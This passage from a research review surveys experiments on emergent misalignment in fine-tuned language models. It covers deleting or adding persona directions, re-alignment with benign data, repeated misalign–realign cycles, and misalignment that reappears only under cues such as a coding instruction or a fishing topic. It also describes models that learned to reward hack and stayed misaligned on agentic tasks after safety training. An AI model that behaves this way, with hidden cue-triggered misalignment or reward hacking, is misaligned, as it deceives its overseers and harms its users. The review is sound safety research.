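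Ordinary fine-tuning gave a misalignment rate of 27.7% on 83 questions, including the original eight, when answers about finance were excluded. With the persona directions deleted, the rate was 0.0% in all three training runs. Average coherence also rose from 86 to 96, so garbled answers do not explain the improvement. Deleting an equal number of random directions left the misalignment rate at 27.5%.

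The rate also stayed at zero when Nadaf used advice on extreme sports instead, and when the deletion left intact the part of the subspace that overlaps the assistant direction. After a second pass through the financial data, the rate was 0.02% with the deletion, compared with 25.3% without it.

The random control is weaker than it looks, because four random directions out of 5,120 carry a tiny share of a model's activity, much less than the persona directions do. Deleting other heavily used directions might also have prevented misalignment, but Nadaf did not test this.

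A more serious problem is that the model no longer learned the narrow task. Before the experiment, Nadaf required the share of reckless financial answers to stay within 5 percentage points of its usual level, but it fell from 90% to zero. The method prevented broad misalignment by preventing the model from learning anything bad, so it doesn't explain why bad advice generalises.

The two outcomes are not independent measurements, because the judge's alignment score determines both, with a threshold of 30 for misalignment on other subjects and 50 for recklessness on finance. Any intervention that raises alignment scores across the board will reduce both. Nadaf acknowledges that the deletion may have removed the model's capacity to represent a bad character, or any character. He could have tested this by checking whether the model could still write a convincing villain on request, a test he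 had available but did not run on this model.

When Nadaf deleted the persona directions only while an already misaligned model was answering, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.9% to 17.7%. The directions therefore seem more important for forming the misalignment than for expressing it. Either the trained model can produce misaligned answers without these directions, or deleting them at three layers is not enough to stop the model from using them.

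### Adding it to an untouched model

In the opposite experiment, Nadaf added the main persona direction to the original model's activations at the same three layers, without any fine-tuning. The strength of the addition is measured as a fraction of the activations' typical size at each layer. The rates below come from the same 83 questions and judge as the removal experiment.

| Strength of the push | Misaligned, persona direction | Misaligned, random direction | Coherent, persona direction |
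|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100% |
| 15% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 100% |
| 20% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 100% |
| 25% | 19.8% | 0.0% | 100% |
| 30% | 45.4% | 0.0% | 98% |

At a strength of 50%, fewer than 5% of the answers were coherent, though most of those were misaligned.

The 45.4% exceeds the fine-tuned model's rate, much as steering with one latent did in Gemma 3. It shows that the original model can already produce broad misalignment if its activations are pushed far enough in the right direction, but not that fine-tuning pushes them as far or by the same route. The same answers give a rate of 58.3% if each answer, rather than each question, counts equally and answers about finance are included.

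This experiment partly addresses the worry about the removal result. If the model needed the subspace only for learning or playing characters in general, adding its main direction probably would not produce fluent, malicious text. Together, the removal and addition results are good evidence that these directions play a causal role in misalignment in this model.

### Why blocking the weights does nothing

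Preventing the weights from changing along the persona directions did not give the same protection. Nadaf trained an adapter on only the matrices that write a layer's results back into the activations, and removed the persona component from every update. The misalignment rate was 26.6%, against 26.7% for the same kind of adapter without this restriction, and the model learned the narrow task equally well.

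This is probably because later layers transform what earlier layers write. Suppose the persona direction is (1, 0) and an adapter may write only along (0, 1). If a later layer, whose weights never change, adds half of the second number to the first, then the adapter's write of (0, 1) becomes (0.5, 1). The activations now contain a persona component that no weight change wrote directly. Restricting the updates only prevents the adapter from writing the component directly, while deleting the component from the activations blocks the effect however it arises, at least at the layers where the deletion applies.

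When Nadaf kept *only* the component of each weight update along the persona directions, the misalignment rate was still 11.5%, though the model learned the narrow task much less well. But misalignment evidently doesn't require that component. A persona can therefore be fairly simple in activation space without being a simple or separable part of the weight change Δ. Nadaf's attempts to edit it out of the weights after training also failed.

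### Spreading the same bad data across subjects

The inference explanation also implies that a fixed amount of bad data should do more damage if it covers more subjects. Someone who gives bad financial advice may just be bad at finance, but someone who is wrong in a harmful way about finance, medicine, sport and code is more likely to be malicious. If the broad change in behavior came only from separate side effects, spreading the data over more subjects should do little more damage than the sum of those effects.

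Training on one subject does affect answers about others. Training on bad financial advice raised the margin on medical questions by 51 nats, and training on bad medical advice raised it on financial questions by 11 nats. (A nat is a unit of log-probability, and a rise of one nat makes an answer about 2.7 times as probable.) Training also shifted activations in very similar directions in the three published misaligned models, which were trained on medicine, finance and sport. The similarity between these directions was 0.90, compared with 0.11 for matched random adapters.

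Nadaf tested the prediction itself by training on about 230,000 tokens of bad data spread over all four subjects. This raised the log-probability of misaligned answers by 128 nats, whereas training a separate adapter on each subject's share and adding the adapters raised it by only 116. A *benign* mixture of the same size and variety raised it by 115, so roughly nine-tenths of the rise did not depend on the data being bad. The remaining 13 nats or so are the evidence for the inference explanation.

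That evidence is fragile. The surplus over the added adapters was well below the size Nadaf had set in advance as meaningful. It also became a deficit of 9 nats when the calculation included the aligned answers, whose probability also rose. A surplus of 6 nats over the benign mixture remained.

On 52 questions, there was a clear difference between the misalignment rates after training on the bad four-subject mixture (26.9%) and the benign one (1.0%), as scored by the judge. The results do not confirm that training on more subjects increases misalignment. Single-subject training averaged 15.4%, but its difference from the 26.9% rate could be due to chance, and the highest rate, 41.0%, came from training on code and finance alone.

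Nadaf concludes that the results as a whole favour inference about the author, on top of a broad drift that any fine-tuning causes. But the largest results don't really decide between the explanations, because accumulation also requires directions that exist before training, serve the narrow task and affect unrelated behaviour. Deleting these directions would prevent misalignment and adding them would cause it, whatever they represent. Only the first-step gap and the surplus from extra subjects bear on the author's intent, and both are small.

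The explanations may also conflict less than they seem to. In the two-number illustration, training only increases the weight on something that code prompts and ordinary prompts share, without any reasoning about authors. If pretraining has given the model a shared representation of reckless authors, because such people tend to be reckless about many things, then an increase in its use is both a side effect of training and a revised guess about the author. The educational data would then matter because it makes that representation less useful for predicting the answers.

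All of these experiments used LoRA adapters on one model of one size. Nadaf cites a replication attempt in which only 2 of 12 open models became misaligned consistently across training runs, so the mechanism may be far from universal.

### When steering away from the persona backfires

Drake and Eberstadt studied other sizes of Qwen2.5 and found that the same data can have different effects depending on how much of the model is free to change. They fine-tuned the 32-billion-weight model on insecure code in two ways, by training a rank-32 LoRA adapter and by updating all the model's weights. On the original eight questions, 3.4% of the LoRA model's answers were misaligned, compared with 0.3% of the fully fine-tuned model's. These are percentages of all answers, including incoherent ones, which lowers the rates. Among the LoRA models, the rate fell from 10.4% at rank 1 to 1.3% at rank 64, while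 higher-rank models tended to be better at writing insecure code.

They propose that a small adapter lacks the capacity to learn a separate skill of writing insecure code, so it uses the existing persona as a shortcut. To test this, they pushed the original model's activations towards the persona and measured its loss on the training data. This reduced the loss on insecure code, while a push in a random direction did not. The persona push also reduced the loss on *secure* code, about 70% as much, so most of the benefit was not specific to bad data. After full fine-tuning on insecure code, the push made almost no difference, as one would expect if the model had learned the skill separately.

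Full fine-tuning on bad medical advice instead of code produced misalignment rates of about 22% in the same model, so full fine-tuning is not generally safe. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that learning to give such advice already takes a model close to general misalignment, so the model needs no shortcut to get there. Wang and colleagues misaligned GPT-4o by full fine-tuning on insecure code, and Drake and Eberstadt explain this by supposing that code lies closer to misalignment in that model. They can't measure that distance, and the supposition makes their account rather easy to fit to any result.

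In their most surprising experiment, the pair fully fine-tuned the 7-billion-weight model on bad medical advice while steering its activations *away* from the misaligned persona. This raised the misalignment rate from 24.2% to 49.7%, averaged over three training runs. Steering in random directions gave rates of 15.5–19.4%, so the increase was specific to the persona.

Drake and Eberstadt attribute the rise to compensation. Suppose that fitting the bad advice requires a push of 8 towards the persona, and the steering subtracts 5. Training must then produce a push of 13 in the weights, all of which remains when the steering stops. Chen and colleagues' preventive steering uses the same effect in reverse. It adds the unwanted trait during training, so that training shifts the weights less towards it.

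Unlike subtraction, deletion sets the persona component to zero however much of it the weights produce, so producing more does not lower the training loss. When Drake and Eberstadt deleted their persona direction while training a LoRA adapter on insecure code, the misalignment rate fell from 4.75% to 1.6%, compared with 4.4% when a random direction was deleted. The model still wrote insecure code nearly as often as the random-direction control. The result comes from a single run with low rates, but it suggests that deletion can reduce broad misalignment without destroying the narrow skill, which Nadaf's experiment could not show.

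The two studies differ on when such an intervention helps. Drake and Eberstadt emphasise the data. They expect removing the persona to help where it is a shortcut, as with code, but say it may make misalignment worse where the persona is part of a more distributed solution, as with medical advice. Nadaf emphasises the operation, since deletion lowered misalignment in both studies and only subtraction raised it. The zero rates after deletion during training on financial and sports advice favour Nadaf's reading, because that advice is as openly harmful as the medical kind. But neither study tested both operations during training on the same data, so differences in model size and training method could still matter.

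The papers also disagree about how similar the effects of different bad datasets are. Drake and Eberstadt trained models on code, medicine, finance and sport, and extracted a persona direction for each dataset from the models' misaligned answers. They corrected for activations varying much more along some directions than others, which can make unrelated directions look similar. After the correction, code and medicine had a cosine of 0.27, and the other pairs had cosines between 0.03 and 0.12. Directions from separate runs on the same code data had cosines of 0.75 to 0.84, so noise between runs explains little of the difference between datasets. Nadaf's cosine of 0.90 for three advice-trained models does not include this correction. In Drake and Eberstadt's data, the correction reduced the cosine between finance and sport from 0.57 to 0.04.

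Interventions support the view that these directions differ in how they affect behavior. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) examines versions of Olmo 3.1 32B trained on insecure code and on bad medical advice. Deleting the medical model's misalignment direction from that model reduced its misalignment rate, but deleting that same direction from the insecure-code model increased its rate. A developer who finds a misalignment direction in one model therefore can't assume that deleting it will reduce misalignment in another, even if both started from the same weights.

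## Restoring the original persona with benign data

If narrow fine-tuning mostly changes which persona a model shows by default, training on a little benign data might change it back. Wang and colleagues tested this on GPT-4o and found that good behaviour spread beyond the subject of the new training data, just as bad behaviour had before. They called this emergent re-alignment. Others have since seen similar recoveries in open models. It is less clear how much the recovery depends on what the benign data contains, since further training of almost any kind might weaken what the model learned from the bad data.

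### Secure code and health advice in GPT-4o

Wang and colleagues misaligned GPT-4o by training it on 6,000 examples of insecure code. They then trained the misaligned model on secure code in one run and on correct health advice in another, using four examples per step. After 35 steps on secure code, the misalignment rate on the 44 prompts was 0.1%, which came from a single ambiguous case. After 35 steps on health advice, the rate was 0.5%, even though the advice was unrelated to code.

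The published sample counts differ. The paper equates the 35 steps with 120 samples, although 35 steps of four samples make 140, and its summary table gives 200. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports that secure code brought the rate to 0% after 30 steps, or 120 examples. The good dataset was 2–3% the size of the bad one on any of these counts.

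That ratio makes recovery look easier than it was. The team's standard recipe used 64 examples per step, so 6,000 insecure examples would have taken about 94 steps. Recovery therefore took a little over a third as many weight updates as the original fine-tuning. The model may also have become misaligned well before step 94.

Even so, the recovery was much faster than a literal reading of the persona selection model would predict. Suppose, as before, that a malicious persona is 50 times as likely as a careful one to write an insecure answer. Suppose also that it writes secure code half the time, so each secure example favours the careful persona by 2 to 1. Cancelling 6,000 insecure examples would then take

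6,000 × log 50 ÷ log 2 ≈ 34,000

secure ones, and GPT-4o needed about 120. The likely reason is that fine-tuning doesn't add up evidence in this way. Once a model predicts the insecure answers well, further examples hardly change its weights, so the last thousand count for much less than the first. The persona selection model may still be right about the direction in which each example pushes a model, but it is a poor guide to the distance.

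### What the good data left behind

Wang and colleagues also tested the model on 179 prompts covering a wider range of misbehaviour. As the model trained on secure code, every kind of misbehaviour became less common, but some took much longer than 35 steps to decline. A few had not returned to the baseline after 180 steps, or 720 examples. The baseline was a model trained only on secure code, because some measures, such as hallucination, get worse after any fine-tuning. Reaching it would therefore not have meant a full return to the original GPT-4o.

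Activation of the toxic persona latent fell during training on health advice but stayed above its baseline. As with the models trained on only 5% bad data, some of the internal change did not show up in the model's answers to the 44 prompts.

The model re-aligned with health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one re-aligned with secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that good data from the original subject reverses more of the original fine-tuning, while good data from another subject mainly suppresses the broad misalignment. The difference between the two models is hard to explain with a simple version of the persona account. If insecure code were only a trait of the bad persona, restoring the helpful assistant should have removed it, whatever the subject of the good data. Either the fine-tuning also taught a separate coding habit, or the bad persona was still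 active when the model wrote code.

### Optimism about AI in Llama 3.1

In *Emergent Misalignment & Realignment*, Tennant, Timm and colleagues put a smaller open model, Llama 3.1 8B, through the same process to test whether optimistic writing about AI could make a misaligned model behave better. They first trained it on 2,752 medical questions with dangerous answers. The model became much more misaligned on the eight standard questions and made far more factual errors, such as naming Mickey Mouse as the author of *Romeo and Juliet*.

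They then trained it on 1,600 questions and answers that a language model had written from six optimistic essays about AI. Misalignment on the eight questions fell essentially to its original level, as did the factual errors. The good data was unrelated to medicine, just as the health advice was unrelated to code, so this is a second model re-aligned with data on a different subject.

This result doesn't show that re-alignment is fast, because the model went through the optimistic data four times and so saw 6,400 examples, more than twice as many as in the medical training. The evidence also comes from only one pairing of model and bad dataset. Training on insecure code barely misaligned Llama, so there was little to reverse. GPT-4o had a misalignment rate of about 6% after a single training run on the same code, but Tennant and colleagues did not try to re-align it.

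Tennant and colleagues didn't quite measure Llama's default persona, either. Before every question, they added an instruction describing the model as an uncensored AI that must do what the user wants. They did this at all three stages, so the comparison between stages is fair, but the "original level" comes from a model already instructed to be less careful.

One published answer suggests that a re-aligned model can score similarly to the original without having a similar character. When asked for three philosophical thoughts, the original model wrote about free will and empathy, and the misaligned one called humans flawed and insignificant. The re-aligned model wrote about whether AI had inverted human agency and who really holds power. A judge might well accept this answer, but it sounds more like a model recently trained on thousands of passages about the future of AI than like the original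 Llama.

A reader commented under the post that training on general text unrelated to AI might have worked just as well, because later training often overwrites what a network learned earlier, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. If this explains the recovery, the training data didn't need to be optimistic.

### Hysteresis and repeated cycles

Testing a recovered model once can't show whether its earlier training still matters. A system shows hysteresis if its state depends on its history as well as on present conditions. An iron bar, for example, stays partly magnetised after someone takes the magnet away. For fine-tuning, write B for a fixed round of training on bad data, G for a round on good data, and m for the misalignment rate afterwards. If only the latest round mattered, then

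m(B, G) = m(G) and m(B, G, B) = m(B).

If the first equation fails, the bad data had an effect that the good data did not remove. If the second fails, the recovered model is easier or harder to misalign than the original.

Rao and colleagues tested for both in Qwen2.5-14B. They used 6,000 financial questions, each with a risky and a safe answer. They trained the model in three rounds, either risky–safe–risky or safe–risky–safe, using a rank-1 adapter and a rank-32 adapter in separate runs. During training, they repeatedly sampled 50 answers to each of the eight standard questions.

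In the bad–good–bad runs, misalignment rose sharply during the first round of risky advice, then fell within about 40 examples of safe advice. The model stayed aligned through the second round of risky advice. Its misalignment appeared to be far lower than after a single round of risky advice, as though recovery had made it immune. But in the good–bad–good runs, an initial round of safe advice did not give the same protection, which is hard to explain if safe advice is protective in itself.

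Rao and colleagues then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they repeated the experiment with safe answers of about the same length, the recovered model could become misaligned again. They saw similar trends with medical advice. The apparent immunity therefore probably came from the difference in answer length.

The paper is inconsistent about which effect this control removed. In the abstract and discussion, Rao and colleagues write that the difference in length largely explained the rapid re-alignment. But in the results section, where they describe the runs, they report that the resistance to a second round of bad data disappeared. They also write that the length-matched models were susceptible to repeated cycles of misalignment and re-alignment, so re-alignment must still have worked. The results section is the better guide, though later papers may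 repeat the abstract's version, as Epifano's *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) does.

The length of the answers may still have made the recovery look faster than it was. A 300-token answer gives a model three times as many predictions to learn from as a 100-token answer, so 40 long answers provide more training than 40 short ones. Rao and colleagues do not report how many length-matched examples recovery takes.

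### Removing and restoring safety training

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, ran more cycles, but they studied the deliberate removal of safety training. They trained models to answer harmful requests, such as requests for malware, and then tested them on 1,900 other harmful requests. Their unsafety score is the share of those requests that received an answer judged unsafe by a majority of three models. Tests of emergent misalignment use harmless questions instead. Restoring good behaviour is also easier in Zhang and colleagues' test, because training a model to refuse harmful requests gives it practice at what the test measures, whereas a model re-aligned with health advice has to extend its good behaviour to unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.

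In the main cycling experiment, Zhang and colleagues misaligned and then re-aligned Llama 3.1 8B over five rounds. They misaligned it with 390 harmful questions, each with an unsafe answer and a refusal, and re-aligned it with 950 examples from a public safety dataset. They used ORPO, a method that trains on pairs of answers and raises both the probability of the preferred answer and its odds relative to the rejected one.

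The first round of misalignment raised the unsafety score from 0.35 to about 0.76. Over the five rounds, scores after misalignment drifted down and scores after re-alignment drifted up, so both kinds of training became less effective. General abilities also declined modestly. With a different public safety dataset, the first re-alignment lowered the score only from 0.74 to 0.63, and the score later settled at about 0.77 after either kind of training.

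In another version, Zhang and colleagues re-aligned the model with the same 390 questions and answers but swapped which answer was preferred. This worked better than either public dataset, but misalignment and re-alignment still did not cancel out. The scores again moved closer together and then levelled off. Since the questions and answers were the same in both directions, a difference in subject can't explain the result. Length might still have contributed, because refusals are usually shorter than full answers.

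The weights give a simple reason to expect this. After each round, Zhang and colleagues merged the adapter into the model and trained a new one on top. With M for a misaligning change and R for a re-aligning one, the weights after two full rounds are

θ₀ + M₁ + R₁ + M₂ + R₂.

The first round returns the model to θ₀ only if R₁ = −M₁. But many other values of R₁ would also make the model refuse harmful requests, and training stops at whichever it reaches. The model can therefore behave safely again with weights that differ from θ₀, and the next round of bad data starts from those weights.

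This is hysteresis in the broad sense, because the effect of a round depends on how many came before it. The model may not retain anything specific from the bad data, though. Repeated training can also make a network slower to learn anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity. One could distinguish these explanations by giving a model several rounds of neutral training before its first round of bad data. If that also weakened the bad data's effect, loss of plasticity would be enough to explain the drift.

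ORPO was the most effective training method for misalignment, while DPO, a related method, was generally the most effective for re-alignment but made the models somewhat less capable. According to Zhang and colleagues, the best method differed because misalignment data contrasts detailed harmful answers with formulaic refusals, which is an easy difference to learn, while safety datasets usually only rank one answer as less harmful than another. Training a LoRA adapter on just 13 examples, one per category of harm, was enough to make Llama 3.1 much less safe.

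### Why realignment can be quicker the second time

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, offer a mathematical account of why models recover so quickly. Let S be the probability that the model gives an aligned answer. In their simplest case, which looks at one next token, a training step changes S in proportion to

p₊p₋ × [(p₋c₋ − p₊c₊) + (o₊ − o₋)].

Here p₊ and p₋ are the current probabilities of an aligned and a misaligned answer. The numbers c₊ and c₋ measure how concentrated each kind of answer is on a few tokens, and o₊ and o₋ measure how much the training data overlaps with each kind.

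Huang and colleagues call the first difference in the brackets the rebound force. If both concentrations are 0.5 and the model is aligned only 10% of the time, the rebound is 0.45 − 0.05 = +0.4, which favours alignment. If the model is aligned 90% of the time, the rebound is −0.4. An extreme state in either direction is therefore easier to reverse. Narrow training data also strengthens the rebound by concentrating the model's answers. Misalignment learned from a narrow dataset should therefore be fairly easy to undo.

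The second difference, the driving force, is the pull of the training data, and it can depend on the model's history. Suppose that before any safety training, a model's aligned answers begin in ten equally common ways, and the safety data always uses one of them. If no misaligned answer begins that way, the driving force is 0.1. After safety training, 80% of the aligned answers begin that way. Training on bad data then makes aligned answers rare but doesn't change how the remaining ones are worded. A second round of safety training therefore starts with a driving force of 0.8 instead of 0.1, even though the model's measured behaviour may be no better than it was before the first.

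Huang and colleagues observed faster re-alignment on the second exposure, which they call the rehearsal priming effect, in experiments on safety, emergent misalignment and text sentiment. Their theory assumes that one training example's influence on other texts stays roughly stable during fine-tuning, and they tested it in short runs on base models, so it may not carry over fully to a heavily post-trained chatbot.

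A model can start to recover faster in a later round and still end that round less safe, so this result is consistent with the drift that Zhang and colleagues found. But it weakens the argument that fast recovery is evidence of a surviving persona. The same effect appeared with sentiment, and a model hardly needs a stored cheerful character to relearn cheerful writing quickly. We would expect fast recovery if the old assistant persona had survived the bad training, but also if only some habits of wording had survived.

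### A fair test of recovery

A fair test needs at least two copies of the same misaligned model, one trained on the good data and the other on neutral data, which neither corrects the bad examples nor concerns harm. If both copies recover equally well, the content of the good data didn't cause the recovery.

The two datasets should also have answers of similar length, and both copies should train for the same number of steps. Otherwise, one copy will get more training even from the same number of examples. Format also matters because the standard judge excludes unrelated code. A dataset that changes how often a model replies in code can therefore change the misalignment rate even if the model's character stays the same.

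Epifano's experiment comes closest to meeting these conditions. He misaligned Qwen2.5-14B with a rank-1 adapter, using equal numbers of bad medical answers and ordinary chat examples. He then continued training for 107 steps on one of three sets of 1,712 examples: corrected answers to some of the same medical questions, correct answers to other medical questions, or new examples of ordinary chat. The answers in each set totaled 113,000 to 130,000 tokens. The misalignment rates below come from 56 questions that Betley and colleagues released, and each rate for a fine-tuned model is an average over three training runs.

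| Training after the bad data | Misalignment rate | Quality of medical answers (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5% | about 22 |
| Ordinary chat | 14.9% | about 60 |
| Correct answers to other medical questions | 2.5% | about 73 |
| Corrected answers to the same medical questions | 2.4% | 75 |
| Original model, with no bad data | about 0.5% | 85.5 |

Ordinary chat removed about half of the added misalignment, and the medical corrections removed about 93%. The content of the good data clearly matters, but a study without a neutral comparison could overestimate its effect roughly twofold. The difference between chat and corrections was 12.5 percentage points, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 5.8 to 19.2 points because there were only three runs. The weaker effect of chat can't be due to too little training, since the chat set had slightly more answer text than the other two.

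The formats did not match fully, because the chat prompts were much longer. Ordinary chat also isn't perfectly neutral, since its answers come from a helpful assistant and are therefore some evidence for the assistant persona. But half of the original training mixture was the same kind of chat, and it had not prevented the misalignment. The chat data seems to have helped mainly after the bad advice stopped.

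The rebound force doesn't easily explain why chat helped at all, because a model with a misalignment rate of 28.5% is still aligned most of the time. In Huang and colleagues' simplest case, the rebound would favour alignment only if the misaligned answers were at least about 2.5 times (0.715 ÷ 0.285) as concentrated as the aligned ones. Training on narrow data could make them that concentrated, particularly on questions where misaligned answers are common, but nobody has measured this in the model.

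*Correct, Don't Delete* also tests whether good data needs to display a careful character. Epifano changed the training mixture before any misalignment had occurred. He removed a quarter of the bad medical answers, which left the misalignment rate at 26.8%, and then added answers to questions about subjects such as bicycles and pets. The rate was 26.3% with answers by human users of a question-and-answer site and 21.8% with answers rewritten by a language model. When he told that model to write as a careful, honest assistant that avoids harm, the rate fell by less than one further percentage point, which could be chance.

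The extra instruction may have made little difference because the language model already wrote like a careful assistant. The gap between its answers and the human ones fits Vetter and colleagues' suggestion that fine-tuning ties a persona to the assistant role most easily through text in the assistant's own voice. However, not all three of Epifano's judges showed a clear gap, and the rewritten answers may just have been better.

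Other work suggests that the choice of benign data matters less. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that several benign datasets reversed emergent misalignment about equally well. According to Epifano's summary, these included correct advice, general-knowledge exam questions and a task in which the model recognises its own writing, and alignment recovered as the model's abilities returned. Exam questions have no obvious connection to character, but they reward correct answers more directly than ordinary chat does, and practice at being correct may be enough to counter training on wrong advice.

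The order of training mattered more. The benign datasets were no longer equivalent when the researchers used them before the bad data to prevent misalignment. In GPT-4.1, only the self-recognition task reduced all four measures of misalignment, so a dataset that reverses misalignment won't necessarily prevent it.

In Qwen, as in GPT-4o, benign data reversed more of the broad misalignment than of the narrow damage. Even after fine-tuning on corrected medical answers, Qwen scored about 10 points below its original quality on medical questions. Epifano did not test whether the model also remained misaligned on prompts that resemble the bad data.

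## Whether the misaligned persona is removed or hidden

About 120 samples of secure code were enough to return GPT-4o to normal on the usual test prompts. A model that passes this test might still be misaligned on prompts that resemble the bad data, or might easily become misaligned again.

The misaligned persona is removed if the bad data no longer affects the model's answers and no longer makes misalignment easier to bring back. The model can still write a villain on request, as it could before fine-tuning. If the persona is suppressed, the model also behaves normally on every prompt, but part of the harmful weight change remains, offset by a later change. If the persona is restricted, the model behaves normally on most prompts but badly on those that contain cues from the bad training data, which Dubiński and colleagues call conditional misalignment.

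Two tests can show whether the misaligned persona was removed or only hidden, provided researchers also run them on the original model. In the first, they ask ordinary questions in a context that resembles the data that caused the misalignment. In the second, they measure how many examples of that data, or how large a change to the activations, it takes to make the model misaligned again.

| Outcome | Ordinary prompts | Prompts with cues from the bad data | Effort needed to bring misalignment back |
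|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | normal | normal | as much as in the original model |
| Suppression | normal | normal | less than in the original model |
| Restriction | normal | misaligned | a cue in the prompt is enough |

Neither test is conclusive. Researchers can only try the cues they think of, so normal answers can't prove removal. Quick relearning doesn't prove that a persona survived either, because of the rehearsal priming effect that Huang and colleagues observed.

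### Benign training in the two-number example

The two-number adapter shows how restriction can arise unintentionally. Code prompts were x = (1, 1) and ordinary prompts were x = (1, 0). Training on malicious code answers ended at a = (0.4, 0.4), which shifted answers to code prompts by 0.8 towards malice and answers to ordinary prompts by 0.4.

Suppose a developer trains the model on benign answers to ordinary prompts, x = (1, 0), until the shift on those prompts is zero. Each step changes a by a multiple of (1, 0), so only the first number changes, and training stops at a = (0, 0.4). The model's answers to ordinary prompts are back to normal, but its answers to code prompts are still shifted by 0.4. The benign data couldn't correct the second number because that number doesn't affect the model's answers to ordinary prompts.

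If the developer uses benign answers to code prompts instead, each step changes both numbers equally and a returns to (0, 0), which means the misaligned persona is removed. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that training on secure code did more than training on health advice to stop GPT-4o from writing insecure code.

When the two kinds of benign data are used one after the other, the second round, on code prompts, starts from (0, 0.4), subtracts 0.2 from each number and stops at (−0.2, 0.2). Code prompts then no longer shift, and ordinary prompts shift slightly away from malice. The malicious shift on code prompts is suppressed rather than removed, because the second number is still 0.2 and the first number cancels it.

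### Insecure code followed by ordinary chat

Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code, then trained separate copies of the resulting models on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 benign chats. The user prompts came from a public Anthropic dataset, and GPT-4.1 wrote the answers. They then asked the eight standard questions both with no added instruction and with an instruction to give the answer as a Python string.

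In GPT-4o, misalignment fell both with and without the coding instruction as the number of chats increased. After 10,000 chats, the misalignment rate on the eight questions was 0.1% without the instruction and 0.41% with it. The original GPT-4o's rate with the instruction was 0%.

Very little misalignment remains. The team sampled 100 answers to each of eight questions from each of three training runs, or 2,400 answers per condition, so 0.41% is about ten answers. They describe the rate with the coding instruction as ten times higher, but the percentages they give differ by a factor of four. With so few misaligned answers, neither ratio is reliable. They also call the misalignment on two of the questions "substantial", but even if those two produced all of it, the average rate on them would be only about 1.6%.

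The effect is probably real, though, because similar patterns appeared in GPT-4.1 and in DeepSeek-V3.1, an open model. DeepSeek-V3.1 still showed some misalignment when given the coding instruction, even after about 43,000 chats. Replacing the chats with Alpaca, another dataset of general requests, gave the same pattern. Other coding cues, including a note that the user was a professional Python programmer, also raised the rate of misalignment.

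The benign chats still reduced misalignment far more than the two-number example would predict. Before any benign training, GPT-4o models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 65% of the time when prompts evoked coding. That test used a somewhat different cue, but a fall from 65% to 0.41% would mean the chats eliminated more than 99% of the misalignment, whereas the example left half of the shift on code prompts. Real code prompts must share much more with ordinary conversation than a single number.

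However, 10,000 benign chats is about 80 times the 120 benign samples that Wang and colleagues used for recovery. Smaller amounts of chat left more misalignment under the coding instruction, so a model trained on only 120 benign samples may retain considerably more.

### Safety training and agentic tasks

The remaining misalignment can be much larger when the test differs from the benign data in more than format. Dubiński and colleagues describe an example from MacDiarmid and colleagues' *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). Models trained in a realistic reinforcement learning pipeline learned to reward hack, which means getting high scores by exploiting flaws in the grading instead of doing the task. They also became broadly misaligned.

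MacDiarmid and colleagues then gave these models standard safety training on chat-like prompts, using reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the kinds of answers people prefer. Misalignment disappeared on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of the earlier misalignment remained on agentic tests, in which a model carries out a task over many steps. They call this context-dependent misalignment.

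The 70% is the highest figure among several tests, so it isn't typical. But it is more worrying than the 0.41%, because carrying out tasks is a normal use of these models, unlike answering questions about dinner guests in a Python string. The models had presumably learned to cheat on work that resembled the agentic tests more than chat. If so, the safety training, like the benign data in the two-number example, gave the models little practice at behaving well in the settings where they had learned to misbehave.

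### Good and bad data in one dataset

The order of training matters a great deal. When Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code and benign chats in one dataset, the models again looked aligned on the eight questions. Average misalignment stayed below 0.4% in GPT-4o and 2.1% in GPT-4.1 with up to 90% insecure code in the dataset. Misalignment was far more common with the coding instruction.

| Insecure code in the training mix | GPT-4o, with coding instruction | GPT-4.1, with coding instruction |
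|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | 25.0% | 43.3% |

In the earlier experiment, GPT-4o was trained on 6,000 insecure code examples and then 10,000 chats, so insecure code made up more than a third of the fine-tuning data. Yet the model's misalignment rate with the coding instruction was 0.41%, less than a fiftieth of the rate when insecure code made up 20% of a mixed dataset. The training settings also differed, but they seem unlikely to explain so large a gap.

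The two-number example suggests why more of the shift remains when the chats are mixed with the insecure code than when they come afterwards. A mixed dataset requires a shift of zero on ordinary prompts and 0.8 on code prompts at the same time, and the only solution is a = (0, 0.8). The full shift on code prompts survives because the insecure examples keep reinforcing it. When the chats come afterwards, the model no longer trains on those examples, so nothing reinforces the shift.

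With the coding instruction in the prompt, the models return not only to writing bad code but also to giving harmful advice, endorsing extreme views and deceiving users on subjects unrelated to programming. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that models learn "conditional personas", so that a seemingly insignificant detail of the prompt can determine which persona answers. Under the persona-shift explanation, benign data has restored the original persona as the default for most prompts, but the misaligned persona remains the default for some.

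A cue can also be a topic. The same team trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of them fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest harmless dishes without fish. It gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. But 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip, and 4.3% were when a user asked about making a quick buck in the maritime industry. The model did as well as the original GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, so a general loss of ability doesn't explain this. GPT-4.1 was less selective and also gave some misaligned answers to ordinary questions.

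More bad data doesn't always produce more misalignment. With the coding instruction, average misalignment across the eight questions rose with the share of insecure code, but on the question about the model's one wish, it peaked at an intermediate share and then declined. The team trained six models at each of three key shares, and the confidence intervals at the peak and the trough didn't overlap, so the decline was not just noise between runs.

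Wang and colleagues' threshold of 75% bad code may not apply to data in which an obvious cue separates the good examples from the bad. Their good and bad examples covered the same subject and had no such cue.

### How clean data can strengthen a cue

Clean data can also do harm. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases in which adding clean data ties a trait to a cue that had little effect without that data. The name comes from homeopathy's claim that dilution makes a remedy stronger.

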